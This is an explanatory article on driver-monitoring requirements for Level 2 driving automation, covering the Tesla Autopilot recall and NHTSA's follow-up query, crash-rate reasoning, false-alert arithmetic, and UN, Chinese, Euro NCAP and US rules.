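The strongest penalty is a one-week suspension of Autopilot. As NHTSA describes it, a driver can receive a strike for letting reminders escalate or for triggering them often, although other conditions may apply. After three strikes, the driver gets a "strikeout" and the car forces Autopilot off. Three or five strikeouts, depending on whether the car has a cabin camera, lead to a suspension. NHTSA's wording is slightly ambiguous, but it asked Tesla for separate counts of strikes, strikeouts and suspensions, which fits this reading. A driver would then need at least nine strikes to be suspended.

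In the month-long Tesla study, the one driver who caused most of the lockouts would probably have lost Autopilot for a week under the new rule. No other driver had enough lockouts to reach the lower limit. The strikes for frequent reminders could affect more people, because they count against a driver who answers every reminder promptly and then looks away again. The effect depends on how many reminders Tesla counts as frequent, which NHTSA's description does not specify.

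Larger alerts could help drivers who had not noticed or understood the old ones, but they do not change when the car classifies a driver as inattentive. None of the five changes directly addresses loss of traction, which accounted for 145 of the crashes.

Tesla began sending the update, version 2023.44.30, on or shortly after 12 December 2023. According to its notice to owners, cars with a cabin camera and recent Autopilot computers came first. *Update Vehicle Software to Incorporate Additional Autosteer Controls* (2023), a Tesla service bulletin from 20 December, says no version was ready yet for older Model S and Model X cars. By 28 January 2026, Tesla had updated 2,007,492 cars, or 98.8% of those recalled, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

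NHTSA closed the engineering analysis on 25 April 2024. It opened a recall query the same day because cars with the update had also crashed and the agency's first tests of the remedy had raised concerns (NHTSA, *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024).

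## Did the recall remedy work?

NHTSA has not said whether the remedy worked. It opened a recall query, RQ24009, on 25 April 2024 to find out, and does not appear to have closed it. The public evidence consists mainly of 20 crashes, a government test that NHTSA describes in one sentence, and a brief outside trial. None of this can show whether drivers became more attentive or crashed less. Tesla has since changed its driver monitoring again and steered customers towards Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which NHTSA excluded from its request for data in the query.

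### Almost every car has the update

Tesla installed the update quickly because it could send the software over the air. NHTSA lists 1,821,966 remedied cars for the first quarter of 2024, or 90% of those recalled. The share passed 98% by the end of that year. Fewer than 14,000 more cars received the update in 2025, which left about 23,700 without it.

These figures show how many cars received the remedy, but not how many owners turned on single-pull activation, the optional part, or whether anyone drove differently afterwards. Tesla also adjusted part of the remedy after releasing it, so two cars counted as remedied may have monitored their drivers by different rules.

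### Why NHTSA doubted the remedy

By the time it opened the query, NHTSA had found 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. They fell into the same three types as the crashes behind the recall:

| Type of crash | Before the recall (Jan 2018 – Aug 2023) | Cars with the remedy (to April 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 (45%) | 9 (45%) |
| Loss of traction | 145 (31%) | 6 (30%) |
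| Inadvertent steering override | 111 (24%) | 5 (25%) |
| **Total** | **467** | **20** |

The mix of crash types is almost identical before and after the remedy. If stricter monitoring had mainly prevented frontal crashes, their share should have fallen. But nine of only 20 crashes were frontal, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 23% to 68%, so the sample is too small to show whether it fell. A remedy that reduced all three types by the same proportion would also have left the mix unchanged.

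NHTSA learned of these crashes mainly through its 2021 Standing General Order, which requires carmakers to report certain crashes involving driving automation. NHTSA's *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2024) lists no injuries or deaths among them and no complaints from owners, though owners are unlikely to complain about getting too few reminders to pay attention.

NHTSA's vehicle test centre had also tested the update. NHTSA reports that, with the cabin camera obscured, the centre could not identify any difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. Covering the camera therefore seems to bring back the old timing. Older cars with no cabin camera may have the same problem, but NHTSA does not say that it tested one. It also gives no results for a car whose camera had a clear view of the driver, where the update may have made more difference, and does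 not report the number of runs or the seconds before each warning.

Consumer Reports tried the update soon after its release and found a similar weakness. Its testers could still use Autopilot with the cabin camera covered. Both trials show what the software lets drivers do, but not how many owners try it. Measuring that would take something like a repeat of the month-long IIHS and MIT study of Tesla drivers, this time with the new software.

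NHTSA's next concern was single-pull activation, an optional setting that makes the car slow noticeably after an accidental steering override. The test centre found that drivers could switch it on or off while driving. NHTSA does not say whether it was on in the cars involved in the five override crashes. Either the slowdown failed to alert the drivers in time, or the setting was off and Tesla had relied on owners to turn it on in a menu they may never have opened.

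NHTSA said Tesla had also changed the "sensitivity and sample window" of the closer monitoring that follows activation, but did not say in which direction. The sample window is the period over which the software assesses the driver. Suppose a driver looks down for three of the first ten seconds and then watches the road for 20. The driver has looked away for 30% of a ten-second window but only 10% of a 30-second one, so a system that gives a warning at 20% would do so only with the shorter window. A carmaker can therefore weaken or strengthen a recall remedy considerably by changing the length of the window.

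Finally, NHTSA asked why Tesla had left two related updates out of the recall. One was meant to reduce crashes caused by hydroplaning, when tyres lose their grip on a film of water. The other was meant to reduce high-speed collisions in lanes where all traffic must turn. NHTSA says it had told Tesla about both problems before the recall.

The hydroplaning update is relevant to the six loss-of-traction crashes because nothing in the recall addressed that type of crash. Those six crashes are poor evidence that the new driver monitoring failed, but they may show that the recall was too narrow. Tesla could argue that carmakers improve their software all the time, and that treating each improvement as the repair of a defect would discourage them from making improvements. NHTSA would have to answer that an update belongs in a recall when the problem it fixes poses an unreasonable safety risk. The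 agency asked Tesla for the expected and actual reduction in crashes from each update, which would help settle whether the risk was unreasonable.

### Twenty crashes and no mileage

The crash counts do not settle whether the remedy worked. NHTSA assigned 216 crashes to the three types in the year to August 2023, or about 18 a month. The 20 crashes in remedied cars occurred within four and a half months of the update's release, or about 4.5 a month. The second rate is about three-quarters lower, but the two are not comparable because the first covers the whole fleet and the second covers only cars that had received the update. Many cars had not received it in the first weeks. NHTSA also called its later analysis preliminary.

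A useful comparison needs a rate:

crash rate = crashes with Autopilot on ÷ miles driven with Autopilot on

Suppose the old rate had been one crash in every 20 million miles. The same 20 crashes would then mean very different things, depending on how far people had driven the remedied cars with Autopilot on:

| Autopilot miles in remedied cars | Crashes expected at the old rate | Crashes found | Change in the rate |
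|---|---|---|---|
| 200 million | 10 | 20 | Doubled |
| 400 million | 20 | 20 | None |
| 800 million | 40 | 20 | Halved |

Even with the right mileage, the crash rate would be uncertain, because a true average of anywhere from 12 to 31 crashes could plausibly have produced a count of 20. Finding 20 crashes would be good evidence of an improvement if the old rate predicted 40, but chance could easily explain the difference if it predicted 25.

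The count is probably too low because some crash reports arrive late. NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla (*Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements*, 2025) after finding numerous reports of crashes that had happened several months or more earlier. One fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023, but Tesla did not report it until 27 June 2024. If a remedied car had crashed in February 2024 and Tesla had taken as long to report it, NHTSA would not have known about the crash when it opened the query. Late reports lower the count of recent crashes most, so they make any recent remedy look better than it is.

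Some crashes may never enter the data. Senator Markey's office points out in a 2026 letter that these may include some of the most serious, because a severe crash can destroy the equipment that reports it.

Early crash reports can also overstate the automation's role. After a Tesla hit a house in Katy, Texas, in June 2026 and killed a woman inside, the driver told police that the self-driving software was on. The NTSB found that he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator to full speed, according to Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026). An early report that the automation was on therefore does not show that it was in control, or that better monitoring would have helped.

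Outsiders can seldom check such details. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes three more fatal crashes in which one of the two systems was reportedly on, and notes that the federal records are redacted. Adding those crashes to the 20 would require knowing which system each driver was using and what software the car had.

### What NHTSA asked Tesla for

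On 6 May 2024, NHTSA sent Tesla 17 requests for information. They cover far more than the crashes, and the answers could support several comparisons that the public figures do not:

| Data requested | What NHTSA could compare |
|---|---|
| Miles with and without Autopilot, by month from January 2021 and by week after 12 December 2023 | Crash rates before and after the recall |
| Weekly Autopilot miles with and without the remedy | Crash rates in updated and not-yet-updated cars at the same time |
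| Hands-on-wheel warnings over the same periods | Warnings per mile under the old and new software |
| Dates of every strike, strikeout and suspension for each car | Drivers' behaviour before and after a penalty |
| Number of cars with single-pull activation on, by week | Whether override crashes become rarer as more owners use it |
| Warnings, strikes and impact speed for each crash after 12 December 2023 | Whether the driver had a warning before the crash, and how long before |

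A simple comparison of crashes before and after the recall could be misleading. The first months of the remedy fell in winter and early spring, when roads are often wet, and Tesla released its hydroplaning update separately. A drop in traction crashes might reflect the weather or the hydroplaning update.

While the update was rolling out, NHTSA could use the weekly figures to control for weather by comparing cars with and without the update in the same week. But Tesla had updated cars with newer hardware first, so those without the update in spring 2024 may have been older or seldom driven. NHTSA asked for mileage by model, model year and hardware version so it could at least compare similar cars.

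It asked for the miles driven without Autopilot but not for the crashes that happened during them. Those crashes would have been a useful check. If they had become rarer at the same time and by the same amount as crashes with Autopilot, the remedy would probably not have been the cause of the decline.

Warning counts are harder to interpret than crash counts. More warnings per mile could mean the software had become stricter or drivers had become less attentive. NHTSA would need to look at warnings and strikes together to tell whether drivers had learned to answer reminders faster, as they did in the month-long Tesla study.

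Suspension records could show whether losing Autopilot for a week changes how people drive. A fall in strikeouts after a suspension would not be enough to show this, because drivers tend to reach the limit during an unusually bad spell and would probably improve anyway. A fairer test would compare cars that had just reached the limit with cars that had stopped one strikeout short. However, the records are kept by car, so a couple who share a Tesla would appear as one driver.

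The crash records would be the most informative about monitoring itself. A driver who crashes 40 seconds after the last warning, with no strikes, met the software's requirements shortly before failing to supervise, which would suggest the rules are still too loose. If a driver crashes during the third warning of a sequence, that driver was warned but still did not pay attention, and an earlier or stronger response might be the better remedy. NHTSA counts any crash in which Autopilot was on at any point in the 30 seconds before, so the records should include drivers who took over too late.

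NHTSA also asked how Tesla had designed the remedy. For each of the remedy's five parts, it asked whether Tesla had predicted how many crashes the change would prevent and whether Tesla had tested the design with human participants. It asked which jobs at Tesla dealt with human factors, the study of how people use machines, and whether those jobs still existed. It also asked about the cabin camera's role before and after the recall. If Tesla had tested the changes on drivers, the results could be better evidence than the crash count, because a trial can measure attention directly, without waiting for crashes to happen.

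### A query still without an answer

Tesla's answers were due on 1 July 2024. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for RQ24009-01* (2024) moved the deadline for seven of them, including those on all five parts of the remedy, to 28 August so that Tesla could meet the requirements of a new upload portal. NHTSA then gave Tesla until 4 September to submit attachments about the updates outside the recall, because of technical difficulties with the portal.

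NHTSA has not since announced whether it considers the remedy adequate. RecallCheck's *NHTSA Investigations*, a third-party list, still showed the query as open in April 2026, and no closing document seems to have followed.

Such a long wait is not unusual. Of the 11 recall queries on that list that NHTSA opened between February and July 2024, five were still open. One of them, about the loss of power assistance for brakes and steering, ended on 11 May 2026 after more than 26 months, according to NHTSA's *Closing Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026). The delay doesn't indicate how the agency will decide, but in the meantime owners have been driving with a remedy whose effectiveness is unknown, and Tesla's products have changed.

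### How Tesla's monitoring has changed

In 2024, version 12.4 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) made the cabin camera the main check on the driver, with steering torque as the fallback when the camera could not see the driver clearly. Drivers who watch the road no longer have to nudge the wheel at intervals, which was a needless distraction and could override the steering by accident. Because the design depends more on the camera, the fallback has to be strict enough that drivers gain nothing by covering the lens. NHTSA's test of Autopilot with an obscured camera is a reason to check this, though it does not show how the newer system behaves.

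In December 2025 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said on X that the latest version of Full Self-Driving would let drivers text, depending on the surrounding traffic. Most US states ban texting while driving.

It is reasonable to adapt the rules to traffic, as the later version of AttenD is meant to do, but it would be safer to base them on something other than the car's own detection of traffic, such as the type of road. A Level 2 driver is there to catch what the automation misses. If the car fails to detect a stopped vehicle, it may also classify the road as clear and relax its monitoring just when it is most important for the driver to be looking up.

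In January 2026 Tesla stopped offering Autopilot on new cars in the United States and Canada. Autosteer is no longer standard there, so buyers get Traffic-Aware Cruise Control and have to pay for Full Self-Driving if they want the car to steer as well. Cars already on the road kept Autopilot, so the recall remedy still matters for about two million of them.

RQ24009 will reveal little about the newer Full Self-Driving system, because its information request covers Tesla's Level 2 features "but not including Full-Self Driving Supervised/Beta". NHTSA did ask which cars had ever had Full Self-Driving, even on a free trial, and when. Those dates could matter a good deal, because if the drivers most inclined to trust automation switched to Full Self-Driving, Autopilot's crash rate could fall even if the remedy had no effect.

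### Does Full Self-Driving warn its drivers in time?

NHTSA is separately examining warnings in Full Self-Driving in two investigations. These investigations mostly concern warnings that the car may be about to fail, not reminders to pay attention.

The larger investigation, EA26002, concerns poor visibility. Full Self-Driving relies on cameras alone, and glare, fog or dust can blind them. Tesla has software that is supposed to detect this and alert the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes nine crashes, one fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, the software did not detect the poor visibility or gave no alert until just before impact. NHTSA also reviewed Tesla's responses and found more crashes in which the car lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it, and did not warn the driver in time.

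Tesla began work on an improved version in June 2024. According to Tesla's own analysis, that version might have affected three of the nine crashes. In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3.2 million cars. The agency is also looking at six more recent incidents. It believes it may not know of every relevant crash, because Tesla said limits in its data kept the company from identifying them consistently.

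NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent on 2 July, says the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that the conditions had impaired the system, or that they were responsible for stepping in. They would not have learned either from gaze monitoring. A driver looking straight ahead can see the glare but not that the software no longer detects the car in front. Someone whose system has worked through hundreds of sunsets has little reason to brake at the next one. Drivers on the Volvo test track similarly waited for their car to stop when it was not going to.

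NHTSA therefore asked Tesla how long its cars take to detect an obscured view, and how long they then take to alert the driver and, where applicable, disengage. If most of the delay comes before detection, louder or earlier alerts will not help, because the car cannot warn the driver about a problem it has not detected. The request has 24 parts, according to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026), and one asks for the background to an internal Tesla document on radar, a sensor the company began removing from its cars in 2021.

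In the same letter, NHTSA asks Tesla for monthly mileage since July 2024 in each driving mode, including Autopilot and manual driving. These figures could help answer the open question about the recall, since they would show how much people still use Autopilot. But they start more than six months after the remedy and do not separate cars with the update from those without it. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for eight of Tesla's answers to 23 September 2026, but the mileage answer was still due on 12 August.

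According to the Associated Press, the other investigation, PE25012, began in 2025 with 58 incidents in which Teslas using the software reportedly broke traffic laws. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) extends the investigation to cover whether the car gives drivers adequate indications and warnings of what it is about to do.

That information is very useful at a red light. A car that slows comfortably from 45 mph, at 3 metres per second squared, begins braking about 67 metres before the line. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard on a dry road needs about 55 metres to stop. Someone who waits to see whether the car will brake has only 12 metres, or 0.6 seconds, to notice that it hasn't. If a display showed early on whether the car had recognised the red light, an attentive driver would have much longer to notice that it had not.

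## How strict should monitoring be, and what do the rules require?

A reminder has to come early enough to be useful, but a car that gives reminders earlier also gives more of them, many to drivers who are already watching the road. United Nations rules that apply in the EU, Japan and elsewhere now allow drivers to look away for five seconds before the first reminder. In the United States, NHTSA has so far dealt with weak monitoring through defect investigations and recalls.

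### Why a good detector can be wrong most of the time

Suppose a driver looks away from the road ahead 1,000 times in an hour, mostly at mirrors, instruments and signs, and 10 of these glances are dangerous. The car's detector catches 95% of the dangerous glances and wrongly flags 2% of the others:

true alerts = 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

false alerts = 990 × 0.02 = 19.8

The driver gets about 29 alerts an hour, or one every two minutes, and two in three are false. Harmless glances outnumber dangerous ones by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate on the harmless ones produces most of the alerts. The figures are hypothetical, but changing them shows which improvements would matter:

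| Dangerous glances caught | Harmless glances flagged | Dangerous glances per 1,000 | True alerts | False alerts | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2% | 10 | 9.5 | 19.8 | 68% |
| 100% | 2% | 10 | 10 | 19.8 | 66% |
| 95% | 0.5% | 10 | 9.5 | 5.0 | 34% |
| 80% | 0.5% | 10 | 8 | 5.0 | 38% |
| 95% | 2% | 100 | 95 | 18 | 16% |

Catching every dangerous glance would make almost no difference to how the alerts feel to the driver. Flagging fewer harmless glances would improve that a lot, even if the detector then caught only 80% of the dangerous ones. However, that detector would miss two dangerous glances an hour, compared with one every two hours for the first detector.

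The last row shows the first detector with a driver who keeps picking up a phone. Five in six alerts are now correct, although the detector is the same. Test drivers at AAA and IIHS look away on purpose, so nearly every alert they receive is correct. A car that does well in their tests could still give a careful owner repeated false alerts.

A carmaker can also reduce false alerts by making the system wait longer before it warns the driver. Drivers usually look away for no more than about 1.6 seconds, so most ordinary glances end before a two-second timer runs out, and nearly all end within five seconds. But a longer delay also means the car travels farther before an inattentive driver is warned. At 70 mph, it covers 156 metres in five seconds.

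### What drivers do with needless reminders

Drivers in the month-long Tesla study promptly answered almost all their reminders, including the needless ones, although people tend to ignore an alarm that is usually wrong. The drivers had good reason to answer, because ignoring a reminder led to an alarm and then a lockout. The more likely harm of needless reminders was that answering became a habit that required no thought about the road.

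Irritated drivers can also cover the camera, fool the wheel sensor or stop using the automation. Giving it up may make them little less safe, since IIHS has found no crash benefit from partial automation. Carmakers have more to lose, because customers who find a feature annoying may not pay for it again, and this gives them a commercial reason to set reminders later than they would for safety alone.

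Euro NCAP's aims for driver monitoring include better reliability and user acceptance. These aims are connected because a carmaker with a more accurate detector can set a shorter time limit without sending more false alerts.

### How soon is soon enough?

NHTSA's data on crashes before the Autopilot recall show roughly how soon a reminder must come to be useful. In 90 of 109 crashes (83%), an attentive driver could have seen the hazard for less than ten seconds before impact, and in 50 (46%), for less than five. If every driver had looked away just as the hazard appeared, a reminder after ten seconds of looking away would have come too late in at least 90 of the crashes, and one after five seconds in at least 50.

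Few glances start at that exact moment, though. A driver may already have been looking down for several seconds when the hazard came into view, in which case the reminder comes sooner after it appears:

time left at the reminder = time the hazard is visible − reminder limit + time already spent looking away

A hazard might be visible for six seconds. A driver at 70 mph needs about 3.5 seconds of that time to react and brake to a stop.

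| Reminder limit | Driver looks away as the hazard appears | Driver looked away 3 seconds earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 4 s left | 7 s left (hazard not yet visible) |
| 5 s | 1 s left | 4 s left |
| 10 s | Too late | Too late |

The two-second limit leaves enough time in both cases, the five-second limit in only one, and the ten-second limit in neither. A driver who has been reading for nine seconds would get the ten-second reminder in time, but the earlier reminders would already have interrupted them.

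Some drivers may also have watched the hazard all along, and the sample leaves out hazards that drivers noticed in time. The data support a limit well below ten seconds but don't show whether it should be two, three or five seconds. IIHS allows up to ten seconds for a good rating, though by then the car must have combined two kinds of alert.

### From 15 seconds to five

Countries negotiate many of their vehicle rules at a forum in Geneva hosted by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). The EU, Russia and Japan apply the forum's rules on Level 2 systems, while the United States and Canada do not.

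The older requirements, in the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 79* (2019) on steering equipment, concern only the driver's hands. According to Mütze (2024), in *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving*, the first warning may come as late as 15 seconds after the driver lets go of the wheel. By 30 seconds the warning must turn red and sound an alarm, and after another 30 seconds the system switches off. Mütze works for the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), which campaigns for stricter rules, and points out that a car at 120 km/h could travel two kilometres in that minute.

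The newer rules, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), took effect in September 2024. They cover "driver control assistance systems", the UN's name for Level 2, and require the car to monitor both the driver's hands and eyes. The table gives the latest times the two regulations allow, counted from when the driver lets go of the wheel or looks away, and how far the car travels in that time at 70 mph.

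| Event | Regulation 79, hands off | Regulation 171, hands off | Regulation 171, eyes away |
|---|---|---|---|
| First warning | 15 s (470 m) | 5 s (156 m) | 5 s (156 m) |
| Stronger warning | 30 s (939 m) | 15 s (470 m) | 8 s (250 m) |
| Instruction to take control | – | – | 13 s (407 m) |
| Final step | 60 s (1,878 m): system switches off | 25 s (782 m): emergency response | 18 s (563 m): emergency response |

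Under Regulation 171, the car may delay the first hands-off warning by up to five seconds if it can confirm the driver is watching the road, and the later steps then move back too. The warnings for both hands and eyes apply above 10 km/h. A carmaker may skip stages or go straight to a stronger warning.

The regulations differ as much in their final step as in their timing. A Regulation 79 system can switch itself off while nobody is holding the wheel. Under Regulation 171, UNECE intends the car to stop completely if the driver doesn't respond.

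The older limits still apply to some new cars, because Regulation 171 excludes steering functions approved under Regulation 79 unless the carmaker declares them part of the newer kind of system. Mütze expects the new rules to replace the old ones eventually. Until then, the first hands-off warning may come ten seconds later in one new car than in another, and only one of the two might check the driver's eyes.

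### Stricter for manual driving than for Level 2

The EU also requires a distraction warning that works when the driver is steering. Above 50 km/h, according to Mütze, it must come within 3.5 seconds of the driver looking away, with 1.5 seconds more allowed in exceptional situations. Between 20 and 50 km/h, the limit is six seconds. At just under 50 km/h, a car travels about 83 metres in that time, often on streets with pedestrians and cyclists. Mütze argues that the slower range should have the shorter limit.

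The EU requires the warning to detect long looks towards the driver's lap or feet, but doesn't require this for the dashboard, where people mount their phones and carmakers put their touchscreens. Regulation 171 does better because it excludes the dashboard and instrument panel from the areas a driver may look at freely, as ETSC had proposed. A long look at a navigation map therefore counts as looking away.

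At highway speed, Regulation 171 lets a Level 2 driver look away for five seconds before the first warning, while the EU normally allows someone driving manually 3.5 seconds. Mütze thinks the negotiators simplified "3.5 plus 1.5" to five and so made an exception the rule. They kept five seconds even though Mütze had asked them, before the vote in January 2024, to choose 3.5 or preferably two. Mütze's reason was that glances longer than two seconds at least double the risk of a crash or near-crash.

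The argument for the longer limit is that the car holds its lane and following distance while the driver looks away, and that a shorter limit would produce more false alerts. The two-second figure comes from manual driving, so it does not show how risk grows when the car is steering. The argument for the shorter limit is that automation encourages longer and more frequent lapses, and that the most important hazards in a Level 2 car are the ones the automation misses. Looking away when one of those appears is at least as dangerous as in manual driving. The evidence on drivers' behaviour favours Mütze's position, though nobody has measured the effect of moving the limit from five seconds to three.

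### What the UN rules leave to carmakers

The Ford in the San Antonio crash counted a 0.2-second look at the road as a return to driving. Regulation 171 sets the same figure as a minimum, but also requires the look to last "for a sufficient duration depending on the situation".

That driver's last looks at the screen were all short, so the five-second limit alone would not have triggered a warning either. Regulation 171 also requires carmakers to address repeated short looks away, for example by requiring a longer look back at the road or warning the driver immediately. The NTSB found that Ford's software failed to account for such looks. But the regulation sets no limit on the number of glances or their total time, so two approved cars could respond quite differently to the same driver.

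The Philadelphia driver would probably have met the definition too, because it depends on where the driver's eyes and head point, and a phone held at the top of the steering wheel is in the direction of the road.

Under the UN rules, a Level 2 system may start only if it can monitor the driver. If the camera can no longer see the driver's eyes later, the system may keep steering within the lane but must not take the car out of it. IIHS, by contrast, expects an alert within ten seconds when something blocks the camera. The UN approach avoids punishing drivers for low sun or a raised arm, but the car relies on the wheel sensor while the camera can't see the driver's eyes.

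UNECE acknowledges in the introduction to Regulation 171 that driver monitoring cannot yet directly detect when a driver's mind has wandered. Approval under the regulation is therefore no evidence that a car would have helped the drivers on the Volvo test track.

### Hands-free driving enters the rules

The original Regulation 171 left its paragraphs on hands-free driving to be written later. A first set of amendments, described in UNECE's *UN R171* (2024), lets carmakers skip the hands-on requests and allows the car to begin manoeuvres by itself. UNECE adopted a second set in June 2026, according to its *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026).

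The second set goes further by letting a car overtake without the driver's confirmation, as ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) explains. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel during this manoeuvre on motorways but must keep them on it everywhere else, including in cities. The main safeguard is a check that the driver is looking ahead. ETSC objects that looking at the road does not show that a driver is mentally ready to act. The Volvo experiment supports this objection, although requiring hands on the wheel did not visibly help those drivers either.

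Some governments had doubts too. UNECE's *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026) records that China's representative asked whether any evidence showed that the earlier versions were safe enough, and whether anyone had evaluated them before amending them again. Norway's representative raised a similar question and welcomed the improvements to driver monitoring, but thought that hands-free driving and manoeuvres begun by the car might bring Level 2 too close to full automation.

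The head of the task force that drafted the amendments replied that each new version added uses for the technology and was not meant to correct safety problems in the previous one. That explains the frequent changes but doesn't answer the question about evidence. The chair of the parent working party said the group would welcome safety data from any delegation.

UNECE's *UN R171* (2026) summarises a proposal to let drivers keep their hands off the wheel on "highway-like" roads at up to 130 km/h. China's expert said the category did not fit the country's road classification, and Norway's expert asked what safety benefit it would bring. The working party amended the proposal in May 2026 and sent it to a vote in November.

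### Can strict monitoring justify more automation?

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, relied on driver monitoring when it approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) in spring 2026. The approval was provisional and at first valid only in the Netherlands. In its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, RDW accepts that the system takes over more of the driving than other systems do, but concludes that "continuous and strict monitoring of the driver" makes it at least as safe.

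RDW tested the system for more than 18 months and has tightened its supervision of the cars since the approval. In its *Explanation of European type approval Tesla with provisional validity in the Netherlands*, RDW stresses that the European and American versions are not comparable. Neither the crashes that NHTSA is investigating in the United States nor the mileage driven there can therefore simply be used to judge the Dutch decision.

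ETSC wrote to RDW in April. ETSC's *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) argues that the system seems to do more than even the second set of amendments would allow.

RDW accepted automation more capable than Autopilot because its checks on the driver are strong, whereas NHTSA had objected that Autopilot's checks were too weak for what the automation could do. Whether RDW's approach works depends on how much strict monitoring improves a driver's response when the car makes a mistake. Eye tracking can stop a driver from reading messages, but it does less to keep drivers from trusting the automation more as it improves. A lower crash rate among Dutch owners than among similar drivers of other Level 2 cars would be much better evidence that the approach works than the timing of the alerts.

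### China's mandatory standard

China will apply its own standard, GB 47955-2026, from 1 January 2027. Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined ADAS systems in intelligent connected vehicles* (2026) reports that 70% of new passenger cars there have combined driver assistance, China's term for Level 2, and that more than 30% can follow a navigation route. The standard sets separate requirements for systems that stay in one lane, those that change lanes and those that follow a route.

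The draft standard that officials completed in April 2026 requires the car to check continuously, while the system is on, whether the driver's hands are off the wheel or eyes are off the road. It sets time limits for prompts to hold the wheel or look back at the road, followed by a warning to take over immediately, according to Gasgoo's *Draft for Approval of Mandatory National Standard*. New models would have to meet every requirement by February 2028, 13 months after the start date, and models already approved would have another year.

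The Chinese draft's lockout is stricter than the UN's in one important way. UN Regulation 171 requires carmakers to disable the system for the rest of the drive after "more than one" emergency response, so a driver has to ignore the whole sequence of warnings twice before the lockout becomes mandatory. News18a reports that the Chinese draft also requires a lockout when the driver exceeds a set number of hands-off or eyes-off instances. If an instance counts even when the driver responds promptly, the rule would lock out drivers who look up at each reminder and then go back to their phones. AAA recommended this kind of lockout in 2022.

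An earlier draft from September 2025 set the lockout at 30 minutes or more, according to Yicai Global's *China Opens Draft Safety Standards for L2 Driver Assistance to Public Consultation*. The April 2026 version required "a specified duration". On a three-hour journey, a 30-minute lockout could be shorter than the UN rule's, which lasts for the rest of the journey, but a driver may be able to end the UN lockout early by stopping and restarting the car.

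The consultation followed a crash in March 2025 that killed the driver and two passengers of a Xiaomi SU7. Yicai Global attributes the crash to the driver's misuse of the assistance system, and says it raised public concern about safety and exaggerated advertising. The new standard therefore covers driver training and user manuals as well as monitoring.

### Euro NCAP's points

Euro NCAP has no legal power, but carmakers compete for its star ratings. Until 2025, alerts for drowsiness and distraction were worth two points. From 2026, driver monitoring is worth 25 points, according to Auto Express's *Euro NCAP car crash safety ratings*.

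Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement* (2024), a version of the protocol published before it took effect, divides those 25 points into 15 for "transient" states and 10 for "non-transient" ones. Another five points are for the driving controls. A car needs continuous eye and head tracking to get the highest scores. Euro NCAP also describes an emergency function that slows the car to a safe stop, or to below 10 km/h, when the driver becomes unresponsive.

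Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026) includes warning tests, intervention tests, a drive on the road and "occlusion accessories", which cover part of what the camera needs to see. These accessories make the programme more demanding in one respect than the IIHS tests, in which the driver wears no sunglasses when eye tracking matters.

A Euro NCAP official told Auto Express that everyone knows the formula for five stars, and that from 2026 testers may vary the driver assistance scenarios to see how sensitive the systems are. Varying the tests would also suit driver monitoring, because a carmaker that knows the exact length and direction of each test glance can tune its software to detect that glance and little else.

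These points count towards the rating of the whole car, so they also reward monitoring during manual driving. Euro NCAP's *Assisted Driving* sets out a separate grade for Level 2 systems, in which driver monitoring is one part of the score for driver engagement.

### The United States relies on recalls

American carmakers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal standards. In China and Europe, an authority must approve a model before anyone can sell it. Sidley's *China Moves Toward Nationwide Autonomous Vehicle Regulation* (2026) explains how the Chinese system differs from the American one. When the NTSB held its hearing on the two Ford crashes in March 2026, the US had no binding driver-monitoring standard that carmakers had to certify their Level 2 cars against.

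The Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act of 2021 told the Department of Transportation to study driver monitoring as a way to address distraction, complacency and misuse of driver assistance, and to start writing rules if it found them necessary. The NTSB wants more than a study, and its recommendations after the Ford crashes resemble Regulation 171 on repeated short glances but go further on objects that a driver holds between their eyes and the road.

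Without a standard, NHTSA can still find that weak monitoring is a safety defect, as it did with Autopilot. A defect case can address a design that no rule-writer foresaw, and it is based on real crashes. But it comes after people have been hurt, and in Tesla's case 28 months passed between the first evaluation and the recall. The case also gave other carmakers no number to design for, since NHTSA never specified how soon a car should remind its driver.

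Europe has less information than the United States about crashes involving Level 2 systems. ETSC says Europe is "driving blind" because it has no central agency that collects and investigates these crashes. According to NHTSA's *Summary Report Standing General Order ADAS L2* (2022), US rules at the time required carmakers to report a crash if a Level 2 system had been on at any time in the preceding 30 seconds and the crash killed someone, sent anyone to hospital, set off an airbag, required a tow truck or involved a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian.

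UN Regulation 171 requires carmakers to monitor safety-critical events, but its definition covers only collisions that happen while the system is on or on standby. In the emergency-scene crashes that NHTSA studied, Autopilot disengaged on average less than a second before impact. If a system switches fully off in that last second, the crash could fall outside the regulation's definition, even though the driver had been relying on the automation until then.

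### The dispute over mandates

Not all manufacturers oppose mandates. CLEPA, which represents European parts suppliers, helped develop Regulation 171 and welcomed it. Some of those suppliers also stand to gain when a regulation requires more sensors.

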